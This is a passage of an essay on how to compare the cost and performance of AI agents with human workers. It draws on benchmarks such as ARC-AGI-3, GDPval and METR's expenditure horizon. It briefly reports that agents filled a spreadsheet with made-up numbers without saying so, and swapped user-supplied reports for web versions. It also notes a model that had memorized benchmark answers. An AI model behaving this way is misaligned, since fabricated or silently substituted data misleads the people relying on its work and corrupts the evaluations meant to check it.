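| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

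The same model can therefore score from 17.5 to 99.9 percent. With the standard harness, the run with no reasoning cost almost twice as much as the run with the most reasoning, probably because a model that plans badly needs more moves, and each move costs money. With the adapter, reasoning effort made very little difference to the score.

The choice of harness still made a difference in the next version. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent in November 2026. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score required the adapter. With the standard harness, the model scored 70.3 percent.

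The right figure depends on the comparison. The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, because every model works under the same conditions. The adapter score is more useful to a buyer who will use the developer's memory features. The adapter also seems closer to fair for comparing a model with a person, because the people in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier and did not have to rely on written notes.

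Tools can instead give the machine an advantage. In a third setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built map readers and route planners for individual games. The people had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

Changing harnesses between models can easily create a false trend. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8 percent with the standard harness, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher with the same harness. Comparing Sol's 7.8 percent with the 99.9 percent Astra scored on a different harness would make the rise look like 92 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol reached 38.3 percent when OpenAI used its own harness with retained reasoning. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, considered different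 settings acceptable if developers clearly report them and the cost.

A harness can also contain a person's solution to the problem. Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, up from zero without it. On a different game, the model scored zero with or without the harness. Some of the credit for the 97.1 percent belongs to the people who wrote the harness.

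### When the test is paid freelance work

Puzzle games and tidy software tasks don't closely resemble the work employers pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses projects that freelancers had already completed for money, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The researchers gave AI agents the briefs and files for 240 of these projects. Reviewers compared each result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of the projects.

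By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9 percent for the previous Fable model. So a model that could finish nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game produced acceptable work on about one freelance project in five.

Half of the projects in the index took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. If METR's 27-hour horizon applied to this kind of work, the best models should succeed on well over half of 11.5-hour projects, but Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent is lower. The comparison is rough, because the human times come from different sources and the models may differ. Still, it fits METR's finding that agents do worse when people judge the whole result. An animation, for example, can have the right length and file format and still look wrong to a client.

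The index's human baseline favors people because it includes only work that freelancers delivered and got paid for. It leaves out freelancers who missed the deadline or whose clients rejected their work, so people effectively score 100 percent. If a client hiring a new freelancer has a 20 percent chance of getting something unusable, the fair standard for the machine is 80 percent. The index also covers only work that someone can deliver as computer files.

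### Training on the test

A model's training data may include a test's problems or answers, which researchers call contamination. The model's score then partly measures memory, while the people in the comparison usually see the problems for the first time. The ARC Prize Foundation found signs of contamination in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's earlier puzzles use numbers to represent colours, and the model matched the numbers to the correct colours in its reasoning even though the prompt didn't name the test or explain the numbers. That strongly suggests the training data contained a lot of ARC material, though it doesn't show that the data included the answers to the hidden puzzles.

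Keeping the test problems secret helps, but a developer can still train on imitations. A model can write puzzles in the style of the public examples, solve them, check the solutions with a program and learn from the ones it got right. After millions of repetitions, it has practised on puzzles so similar to the hidden ones that few of the hidden ones are new to it. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not the developers intended it. It therefore deliberately made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, and leaves public-game scores off its official leaderboard.

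Whether such training makes a comparison unfair depends on the claim. ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, so practising on imitations defeats the purpose. A claim about a job can allow practice on similar work, since an employer wouldn't object that a bookkeeper had already seen a thousand similar ledgers. But the practice can't include the test problems themselves, because knowing the answers to last year's ledgers doesn't help with this year's.

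### Tasks that favour people or machines

The ARC Prize Foundation tried 414 candidate games on people, and the finished test has 135. The foundation included only games that at least two people could finish, and rejected levels that a player pressing buttons at random would win more than once in 10,000 tries. These are reasonable rules for a test of learning, but they select for things people can do. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent. The same generation of models was already doing useful work for programmers, so it would have been wrong to conclude from these scores that the models were a hundredth as capable as a person.

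Other tests favour machines. Nordhaus's Dell was worth 22 billion clerks because the task was addition. Tests that a program can mark have a milder version of this bias. Testers like them because they are cheap to run thousands of times, but they are also well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct answers. Models therefore get the most practice at the kind of work that is easiest to test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that recent gains may be smaller on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

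To test a claim about a whole job, a tester should draw tasks in proportion to how workers spend their time, and choose them before seeing how the machine performs. Suppose a bookkeeper spends half the week entering invoices, 30 percent matching payments and 20 percent sorting out disputes. A machine gives acceptable results on 90 percent of the invoices, 60 percent of the payments and 20 percent of the disputes. Weighted by time, it can handle 67 percent of the work. A test of only one kind of task could put that figure as low as 20 percent or as high as 90.

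## Pricing the person and the machine on one task

A machine that gives acceptable results on two thirds of a bookkeeper's work may still not be worth buying, because someone has to find the bad results, redo them, and pay for any mistakes that nobody noticed. Cost per accepted result is everything the buyer spends, including on failed attempts, checking, redone work and unnoticed mistakes, divided by the number of results good enough to use. It can be many times the price of one attempt.

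### A $5 attempt at a $100 job

Suppose a person takes an hour to do a job and charges $100. A machine attempts the same job for $5 and gets it right half the time. Someone on the same pay spends 15 minutes checking each result, which costs $25, and the person redoes the failed jobs from scratch. Over 100 jobs, the buyer spends $500 on the machine, $2,500 on checking and $5,000 on redoing 50 failures. The total is $8,000 for 100 good results, or $80 each, so the buyer saves 20 percent even though each machine attempt costs 95 percent less than hiring the person.

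The same calculation as a formula is

cost per accepted result = M + R + (1 − p) × H

where M is the price of an attempt, R is the cost of checking it, p is the machine's success rate, and H is what the person charges for the job.

| Machine's success rate | A person checks each result | A free program checks each result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $100 | $75 |
| 50% | $80 | $55 |
| 90% | $40 | $15 |

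The machine saves money only if its success rate is higher than (M + R) ÷ H, which is 30 percent when a person does the checking. Below that, it is cheaper to give the job straight to the person.

On hard tasks, current systems can be close to that line. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI agents one attempt at each of 75 healthcare tasks, such as correcting X-ray reports, and their success rates ranged from 32.0 to 57.3 percent. At the prices in the example, the weakest agent would save the buyer 2 percent and the strongest, which used Claude Opus 5.5, would save 27 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 50.7 percent of tasks at a much lower cost, but when each failure costs $100 to redo, Opus's extra 6.6 points save an average of $6.60 per attempt.

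The buyer could also let the machine try again. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the machine needs two attempts on average, so a good result costs $60 if a person checks the work and $10 if a free program does. But attempts often aren't independent, because a model may fail some tasks every time, as METR found with GPT-5. If the machine in the example can never do half of the jobs, retrying each failure once never succeeds and raises the average cost from $80 to $95.

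Fixing failed results may cost less than starting again. If the person can fix each in 20 minutes, the average cost falls to about $47.

Mistakes that get past the checker can cost more than everything else. Suppose the checker misses one bad result in ten, so that five jobs in every 100 go out wrong, and each costs $1,000 to fix. That adds $50 to the average cost per job and saves only $5 in redone work, which brings the total to $125 and makes the machine more expensive than the person. A fair comparison should also include the cost of the person's undetected mistakes, and of checking the person's work if the employer normally does that.

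### How a 474-fold saving became 15 percent

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, and said that leading models could do them "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts. OpenAI added that these figures cover only the models' running time and usage charges, not the work of supervising the model, asking for revisions and fitting it into a workplace.

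In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated some of the missing costs. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. Other experts in the same occupation then graded the model's work against a professional's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks in this part of the study, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361, and a grader needed 109 minutes, worth $86.

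The researchers then applied the formula above. They counted an attempt as successful only if the grader preferred the model's work to the professional's.

| Model | Success rate | Times cheaper, counting only the attempt | Times cheaper with one attempt, a check and redoing | Times cheaper with repeated attempts and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
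| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

An attempt by GPT-5 cost about 76 cents. Checking its work and redoing it when necessary raised the average cost of a task to $307, which is 15 percent less than the professional's $361. GPT-4o was the cheapest model per attempt, but it failed so often that using it cost more than having the professional do the task without it.

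The test of success was strict, because a buyer may be happy with work that is slightly worse than a professional's. Other experts re-rated a sample of the results where GPT-5 had lost, and judged about 29 percent bad or catastrophic and the rest acceptable or even better than the professional's work. If a buyer accepts everything except the bad and catastrophic results, GPT-5 succeeds about 82 percent of the time and the average cost falls to about $151. The $86 for checking may also be too high, since graders had to compare at least two pieces of work and explain their rankings.

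Other choices favoured the model. The instructions included everything needed for the task, whereas people at work often have to find out what a client wants. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length. The calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, or nearly two in every 100 tasks. If the checker missed one in ten of these, an average loss of about $30,000 for each one missed would cancel the saving of $54 per task.

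These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the table is a better guide to the method than to what a buyer would save today. But the standard for acceptance still matters with newer models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Agents against freelancers

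In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared people with AI agents more directly. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, chose 16 computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three people for each task through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and gave the same tasks to four agents. A program checked how much of each task each person or agent had completed correctly.

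The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. The researchers could estimate costs for two of the four agents, both of which used software called OpenHands. Each attempt cost $0.94 with GPT-4o, about 1/26 of the freelancers' price, and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, about a tenth. The agents were also much faster, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the freelancers'.

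Wang and colleagues didn't calculate a cost per accepted result, but their prices limit how much a buyer could spend on checking. Suppose the $2.39 agent succeeds half the time and paying a freelancer to redo the failures adds $12.40 per task, averaged over all tasks. If checking costs $10 a task, the buyer pays the same as if the freelancer had done everything. Ten dollars might cover a quick look at a web page, but it might not be enough to catch the kind of failure that worried the researchers most. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it put made-up but plausible numbers in a spreadsheet without saying so. Catching that requires rereading the bills, which is a large part of the original job.

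Another agent had trouble reading company reports that the user supplied, so it used different versions from the web. Some freelancers did more than the task required. Two thirds of those who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents designed only for laptops. A client who would pay extra for that would get a better product for the freelancer's $24.79.

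The study also has some evidence on how much time it takes to repair AI's work. Freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3 percent faster than those who didn't use it. Those who handed the whole task to AI were 17.7 percent slower, largely because they had to check and debug its work. The evidence for the slowdown is weak, because about a quarter of the freelancers' recorded sessions involved AI and a quarter of those users handed over the whole task, which suggests only about three cases. The freelancers who handed over the whole task also seem to have been less skilled at the tasks.

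The speedup also complicates the comparison, because the real alternative to a machine may be a person who uses AI. In the example, a person who works 24.3 percent faster with AI would charge about $80 for the $100 job, which is no more than the machine costs once someone has checked its work and redone the failures.

### When most attempts fail

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost per usable result for work that AI agents usually get wrong. Five agents tried to write practice tasks for training another AI model. A usable task had to be free of eight defects, such as copying an existing problem or failing to check the answer. It also had to be the right difficulty, meaning that the other model solved it one to four times in six tries. Each agent made 48 attempts of about 45 minutes. The number of usable tasks below is calculated from the two prices.

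| Agent | Cost per attempt | Usable tasks from 48 attempts | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.50 | 5 | $4.81 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | $1.53 | 7 | $10.49 |
| Kimi K3 | $2.23 | 9 | $11.88 |
| GLM-5.3 | $3.50 | 9 | $18.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.77 | 10 | $27.69 |

The prices that make DeepSeek look like the best buy don't include checking. In the study, checking meant running the other model six times on each new task and paying for an AI judge. If checking costs $20 an attempt, a usable task costs $197 from DeepSeek and $124 from GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek costs more because the buyer has to check nearly ten of its attempts to find one usable task.

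The cost of checking an agent's work also changes the value of giving it more time. When Luo and colleagues gave Kimi K3 180 minutes instead of 45, the cost per attempt rose to $7.62 and the share of usable tasks rose from 19 percent to about 60 percent. The cost per usable task barely changed, from $11.88 to $12.62, but if each attempt had also cost $20 to check, it would have fallen from $119 to $46.

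The study doesn't report what a person would charge to write such a task, so it can't show whether any of these agents is cheaper than a person.

### What to charge for the person

The person's $100 could be a wage, a freelancer's fee or the full cost of employing someone. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, uses $150 an hour to cover a skilled worker's salary, benefits and overheads. In the paper's model, an AI agent attempts a one-hour task for $17.60 and succeeds 87 percent of the time, and supervision adds $22.50. Each success then costs $42.70, more than half of it for supervision. Stakenborg also modelled longer tasks, on which the agent fails more often and can cost more per success than the person.

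The full employment cost is the right figure if the employer would otherwise hire someone. If the employee stays and gains a free hour, the employer saves nothing directly and benefits only from what the employee does with that hour. A freelancer's fee has to cover benefits and unpaid time between jobs, but the client also spends time finding and briefing the freelancer.

Patwardhan and colleagues used median wages for each occupation, which come to about $54 an hour, and noted that this probably understates the market cost of such experienced people. The choice of wage hardly affects their result, because human labour makes up nearly all of the $307. Doubling every wage would roughly double both sides of the comparison and leave the saving at about 15 percent.

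Wages matter much more when the machine does most of the work. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, built software that writes and demonstrates computer tasks for AI agents at 60 cents each. For comparison, they priced the human work of preparing a task for existing tests at $4 to $50 if it takes two hours and $34 to $425 if it takes 17, which works out to $2 to $25 an hour. The software could be 57 to 708 times cheaper than people on the 17-hour tasks, depending only on the wage.

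With different hourly pay, the $5 attempt gives these results:

| Hourly pay | Person alone | Machine, 50% success, person checks | Machine, 90% success, free program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2 | $6.50 | $5.20 |
| $25 | $25 | $23.75 | $7.50 |
| $100 | $100 | $80 | $15 |

A machine can therefore match human performance at human cost in one country and be too expensive in another. The buyer should compare its cost with the pay of someone who could be hired for the job. If the work requires a licence to practise law in Ohio, the relevant pay is that of a lawyer licensed there, not a $2 wage somewhere else.

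### What to charge for the machine

A buyer should normally use the price the AI company charges. An economist who wants to know what resources the work uses should instead estimate the company's cost of doing the work, because the price may include a large profit or be set below cost to win customers.

The same work can cost very different amounts even at a published price. An agent may reread a long record of its work at every step, and companies usually charge less for text their systems have recently processed and stored (caching). In the AutoDataBench study, caching never took effect for GLM-5.3, and its 48 attempts cost $746.55. Luo and colleagues estimated that the attempts would have cost $168.20 with normal caching and used that figure, which lowered the cost of each usable task from $83 to $18.69. The corrected price is better for comparing models, but a buyer whose caching failed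 in the same way would pay the higher one.

The harness can also change the cost and the success rate, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a long prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files for errors, and graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. If redoing a failed task costs $361, that gain is worth about $18 a task, far more than the 76 cents an attempt costs.

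Someone has to write the prompts, connect the model to the company's files and test the result. If that costs $5,000 and the machine saves $20 a job, as in the example, the buyer needs 250 jobs to get the money back. For a task that comes up once a month, that would take more than 20 years. A new employee also needs training, so the comparison should include set-up costs for both or for neither.

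### Why a price needs a date

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 became a well-known example of an AI that could match people, but at a much higher price. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that an early version solved 75.7 percent of 100 private puzzles in a cheaper setting and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computing. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would cost about $5.

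The model's price was harder to establish, because that version never went on sale. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles in the cheaper setting. ARC Prize changed the prices it used in March 2025 to match OpenAI's o1-pro, and again in December 2025 to match o3-pro. The run used 111 million tokens, so the effect of each change is easy to calculate.

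| Date of the price | Price per million tokens | Cost per public puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $60 | $17 |
| March 2025 | About $600 | $167 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $22 |

The third cost is calculated from the new token price. ARC Prize still lists $167 for this run, although its other o3 figures use the December 2025 price. A reader could easily compare two settings on the page without noticing that their prices come from different dates.

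News reports added further errors. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gave about $200 a puzzle for the cheaper setting and $3,400 for the one that used 172 times as much computing. But 172 times $200 is $34,400. A price of $3,400 would fit about $20 a puzzle for the cheaper setting.

At the December 2025 price, o3 cost $26 per private puzzle in the cheaper setting and $4,560 in the more expensive one, or about $35 and $5,200 per correct answer. With the extra computing, o3 solved about 12 more puzzles for another $453,000, or roughly $38,000 each. Even the cheaper setting cost several times as much as a person.

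Within a year, developers were building much cheaper systems for this kind of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry scored 24 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents a task, or about 83 cents per correct answer. Data Phoenix put the human cost on that test at $17 a task. That is about 20 times the entry's cost per correct answer, but the comparison leaves out the three quarters of puzzles that the entry couldn't solve. If a free check could identify its correct answers and people solved the rest, the average cost would be about $13 a task, 23 percent less than using people alone.

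Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a six-month-old price is 3.6 times too high. But estimates of the rate vary widely with the test and the method used. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found prices falling 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fits a trend to the same programming results in three ways and gets halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, which would mean annual falls of about 30-fold, 370-fold and 3,200-fold.

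These rates are for a fixed level of performance, but buyers often want the best model available. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running leading models rose about three- to eighteenfold a year, even though prices per token generally fell. A company that always switches to the newest model may therefore pay more while the price of last year's performance falls sharply.

Cheaper attempts may not make the whole job much cheaper, either. A 13-fold price cut would bring the $5 attempt down to 38 cents. With a person checking and a 50 percent success rate, the cost per accepted result would fall only from $80 to about $75. With a free automatic check and a 90 percent success rate, it would fall from $15 to about $10. In the first case, raising the success rate by five percentage points would save slightly more than the price cut.

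## How the comparison changes with the size of the job

A machine that costs a twentieth as much as a person on a one-hour job may cost more than a person on a month-long job. People's output rises roughly in line with their pay, so a programmer paid for eight hours gets about eight times as much done as one paid for a single hour. But AI agents often make most of their progress early, and after that each extra dollar buys less.

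Suppose a company wants a program to run faster. A person speeds it up by 1 percent for every $1,000 of pay. An agent speeds it up by 1 percent for the first $100, and by another half a percent each time the total spent on the agent rises tenfold.

| Budget | Person's improvement | Agent's improvement | Agent's improvement divided by person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| $1,000 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
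| $10,000 | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |

On a budget of $100, the agent is ten times as good value for money as the person, but at $10,000 it is a fifth as good. A price ratio therefore means little without a stated budget, since an advertiser could truthfully quote the first ratio and a sceptic the second.

The company may not be able to get round this by running the $100 agent a hundred times. METR explains why with what its researchers call an apple-picking model. The agent quickly picks the fruit it can reach, leaving little for a second run. A person picks more slowly but can reach more of the tree. In this model, an agent does worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on, while earlier work by people doesn't change how agents and people compare. In two older tests of AI research skills, RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones.

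### Ord's hourly cost

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, doesn't include what the attempt cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether horizons were growing partly because each attempt used more and more computing. By Ord's figures, models had become 4,000 times larger over seven years and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Better efficiency had offset some of this growth, but perhaps not all.

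If horizons and costs both triple every year, a machine's price relative to a person's stays the same. If costs grow faster, the machine becomes more expensive relative to a person with each new record. Ord compared that possibility to Formula 1, where the cars show what engineers can do regardless of cost.

Ord's "hourly" cost is the cost of attempting a task at the model's time horizon, divided by the time the task takes a person. If a model has a two-hour horizon and an attempt at a two-hour task costs $20, the model's hourly cost is $10, even if the model finishes in ten minutes.

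METR couldn't simply supply the cost of each horizon. It keeps running a model until the results stop improving, and some of its totals include a lot of spending that achieved nothing. Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the horizon each model reaches against the money spent per task. Both scales are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper lines are further to the left. Ord then marked two points on each model's curve:

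1. The "sweet spot" is where the cheapest of these lines just touches the curve. It gives the lowest hourly cost the model ever achieves.
2. The "saturation point" is where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. From there, spending 10 percent more lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent. Ord concedes that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

Strictly, diminishing returns begin a little before the sweet spot, though Ord describes it as the point where they begin. At the sweet spot, an extra dollar buys exactly as much as the average dollar spent so far, and beyond it the average falls.

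The lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. But the models cost much more per hour on the longest tasks they could manage. Grok 4's rate rose to $13 by the start of its final plateau, and the rates for OpenAI's models rose to the human rate or above. The last column below is the hourly cost multiplied by the length of the task.

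| Who does the work | Length of task | Hourly cost | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 45 minutes | $120 | $90 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 |
| Person | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

A two-hour task costs 2.7 times as much as a 45-minute task when a person does it, and about 25 times as much when GPT-5 does it. GPT-5 fails half the time at both lengths, because the horizon is defined as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a person redoes the failed tasks, the average cost of using GPT-5 is $55 for the shorter task, compared with $90 for a person alone, and $360 for the longer one, compared with $240. These averages don't include the cost of checking GPT-5's work.

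Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, part of METR's trend came from unsustainable spending, and practical use of AI agents would fall further behind the horizons METR reported.

### How strong the evidence for rising costs is

Ord listed several weaknesses. The chart covered only a few models, and he judged the relationship by eye, without fitting trend lines or plotting costs against release dates. Some curves jumped at the end because the model didn't answer until its budget had almost run out, which makes it hard to tell where the plateau starts. METR had also estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of the older o1, so their true costs could be several times lower. At a third of the estimated cost, GPT-5 would cost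 $40 an hour on two-hour tasks and o3 about $117 at its limit, almost the same as a person. A later METR chart that counted tokens instead of dollars showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others, though longer horizons were still associated with higher token use.

Another problem is that the chart shows spending limits, which can be much higher than the actual bills. Each point gives the horizon a model would have if METR stopped every attempt at a certain cost and counted the unfinished ones as failures. Raising the limit from $10 to $100 might let the model finish a few eight-hour tasks, which could lengthen its horizon from one hour to two. But the model may still need only a few dollars for a two-hour task, so dividing $100 by two hours would give $50 an hour, much more than the model's actual cost for tasks of that length.

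METR's records of individual attempts suggest that this effect is large. GPT-5's successful attempts at one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29, although it needed a spending limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. At list prices, successful attempts near the leading models' horizons have cost roughly 3 percent as much as a person, and that share has not risen as the horizons have grown. These figures make the models look somewhat cheaper than they are, because the tasks they complete may be the cheaper ones of a given length, and because failed attempts also cost money. Including the failures raised the median for o1 and o3 but made little difference for most other models.

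Ord was probably right that a model's last gains cost far more than its first, but the claim that hourly costs rise from one generation to the next looks much weaker.

METR (2026), a July review of ways to measure agents' ability, suggests that cheaper work is only part of the progress between generations of models, and that new models tend to make the most difference at high spending, where they get results that earlier models could hardly have achieved at any price. It cites Jessica McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models had improved mainly by completing more tasks, more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens. A model whose results keep improving for longer as spending rises changes the comparison with people most on large jobs.

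### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy below that budget and the person is the better buy above it. If *A*(*x*) is the agent's improvement for *x* dollars and *H*(*x*) is the person's, the horizon is the largest *x* for which *A*(*x*) ≥ *H*(*x*). For the company speeding up its program, the horizon is about $1,600, where both achieve a 1.6 percent improvement.

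METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In an earlier note, METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The speedrun is real research, though on a tiny scale. The first 20 records mostly reused or adapted published techniques, but a third of the later ones contained original ideas. The contest also produced Muon, a training method later adopted by the developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2.

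To draw the human curve, METR had to estimate what people's progress had cost. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who thought that six of their records had together taken about 142 hours and made training 9.8 percent faster, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each record from its code, and raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. It settled on about 16 hours per 1 percent, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500.

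The effort behind individual records varied widely. One took five hours and gained 1.3 percent, and another took 16 hours and gained 0.3 percent, so the time needed for each 1 percent gain ranged from about four hours to 53. The average stayed fairly steady, though, while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This average leaves out a lot of work, including about 500 more hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that an average record took the two contributors. Counting it could double the estimated human effort.

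METR then had six models try to improve on record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run could last five days and cost up to $10,000. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have found no improvement, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1 percent. At $2,500 per 1 percent, people would have achieved 4 percent for $10,000.

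A horizon of $3,300 pays for about 22 hours of a researcher's time. People had put an estimated 1,650 hours, or $250,000, into the speedrun. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far made very little difference to the speedrun.

Some of the improvements were also less useful than they appeared. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted those that produced about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by studying its own training logs. Other changes worked only because they were tuned to the exact target, and many were small adjustments to settings that would help little with other models. The horizons of up to $3,300 include the rejected changes.

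### How the assumed human cost changes the answer

METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher cost for people's work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. It also changes which model ranks higher, although the two are close in the first row.

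The agent's curve explains the size of the jump. Dividing the horizon by the human cost per 1 percent gives the improvement at which the two sides draw level. For Opus 4.8 this is 0.12 percent in the first row, 1.32 percent in the second and 1.44 percent in the third. If people are cheap, they overtake the agent before it has found its main improvements. If they cost $2,500 or more per 1 percent, the agent has found nearly all the improvement it will find by the time they draw level, and raising the assumed human cost mostly raises the price of matching that improvement. The $14,400 figure is higher than the $10,000 limit on a run, so it seems to depend on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing more beyond that limit.

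Opus 4.8's improvement of about 1.4 percent is therefore a more reliable result than any of its horizons. METR makes a similar point but still considers a rough measure useful for comparing models. However, quoting "$3,300" without the $2,500 behind it leaves out the most important number.

METR included computing in the cost of the agents' work but not in the cost of the human contributors' work. The agents had constant access to 32 H100 chips, and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. The contributors mostly used one chip at a time, and each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. For the contributor with 18 records, that is around $200 a record, which would add only about 5 percent to the $3,600 cost of 24 hours of labour.

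The agents' computing bill hardly affects the $3,300 horizon, though it looks like a bigger source of unfairness because METR thought its harness wasted a lot of experiments. If Opus 4.8 had found the same improvements with free computing, it would still have stopped at about 1.5 percent. People could match that for $3,750, so the horizon could not have been higher than $3,750. To go much higher, the agent would have had to use the money it saved to find further improvements. This supports METR's view that a more efficient harness would lower costs without dramatically changing the horizon.

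### When to switch from the agent to a person

At the expenditure horizon, an agent saves nothing, because it and a person have achieved the same thing for the same money. The horizon is therefore not a measure of how much the agent saves. The saving is largest at a lower level of spending, where the next dollar would buy as much improvement from a person as from the agent.

For the company speeding up its program, that happens after about $217. By then the agent has sped the program up by 1.17 percent, which would have cost $1,170 in wages, so it has saved about $950. With $10,000, the company would get a speedup of 2 percent from the agent alone, 10 percent from the person alone, and about 11 percent if it spent $217 on the agent and the rest on the person.

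This assumes that the person makes progress at the same rate after the agent has taken the easy improvements. That is true in the apple-picking model but may not be in practice. If the agent finds the ideas a person would have tried first, the person has to start with harder ones.

METR's two curves also cover only people working alone and agents working alone. A person who uses an agent throughout the job might do better than either, but METR cites its own 2025 research as evidence that people can do worse with AI help than without it.

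### When the measure fails

The expenditure horizon works best when progress comes in small, regular steps. If a problem needs one breakthrough after months of failure, a few runs aren't enough to estimate how much progress a dollar buys on average. An agent's past exposure to the problem can also distort the result. METR discarded an earlier set of runs that started from record 12 because Claude Opus 4.7 had memorized later records and applied them. Even record 78 included some work by AI agents, which probably made the horizons shorter.

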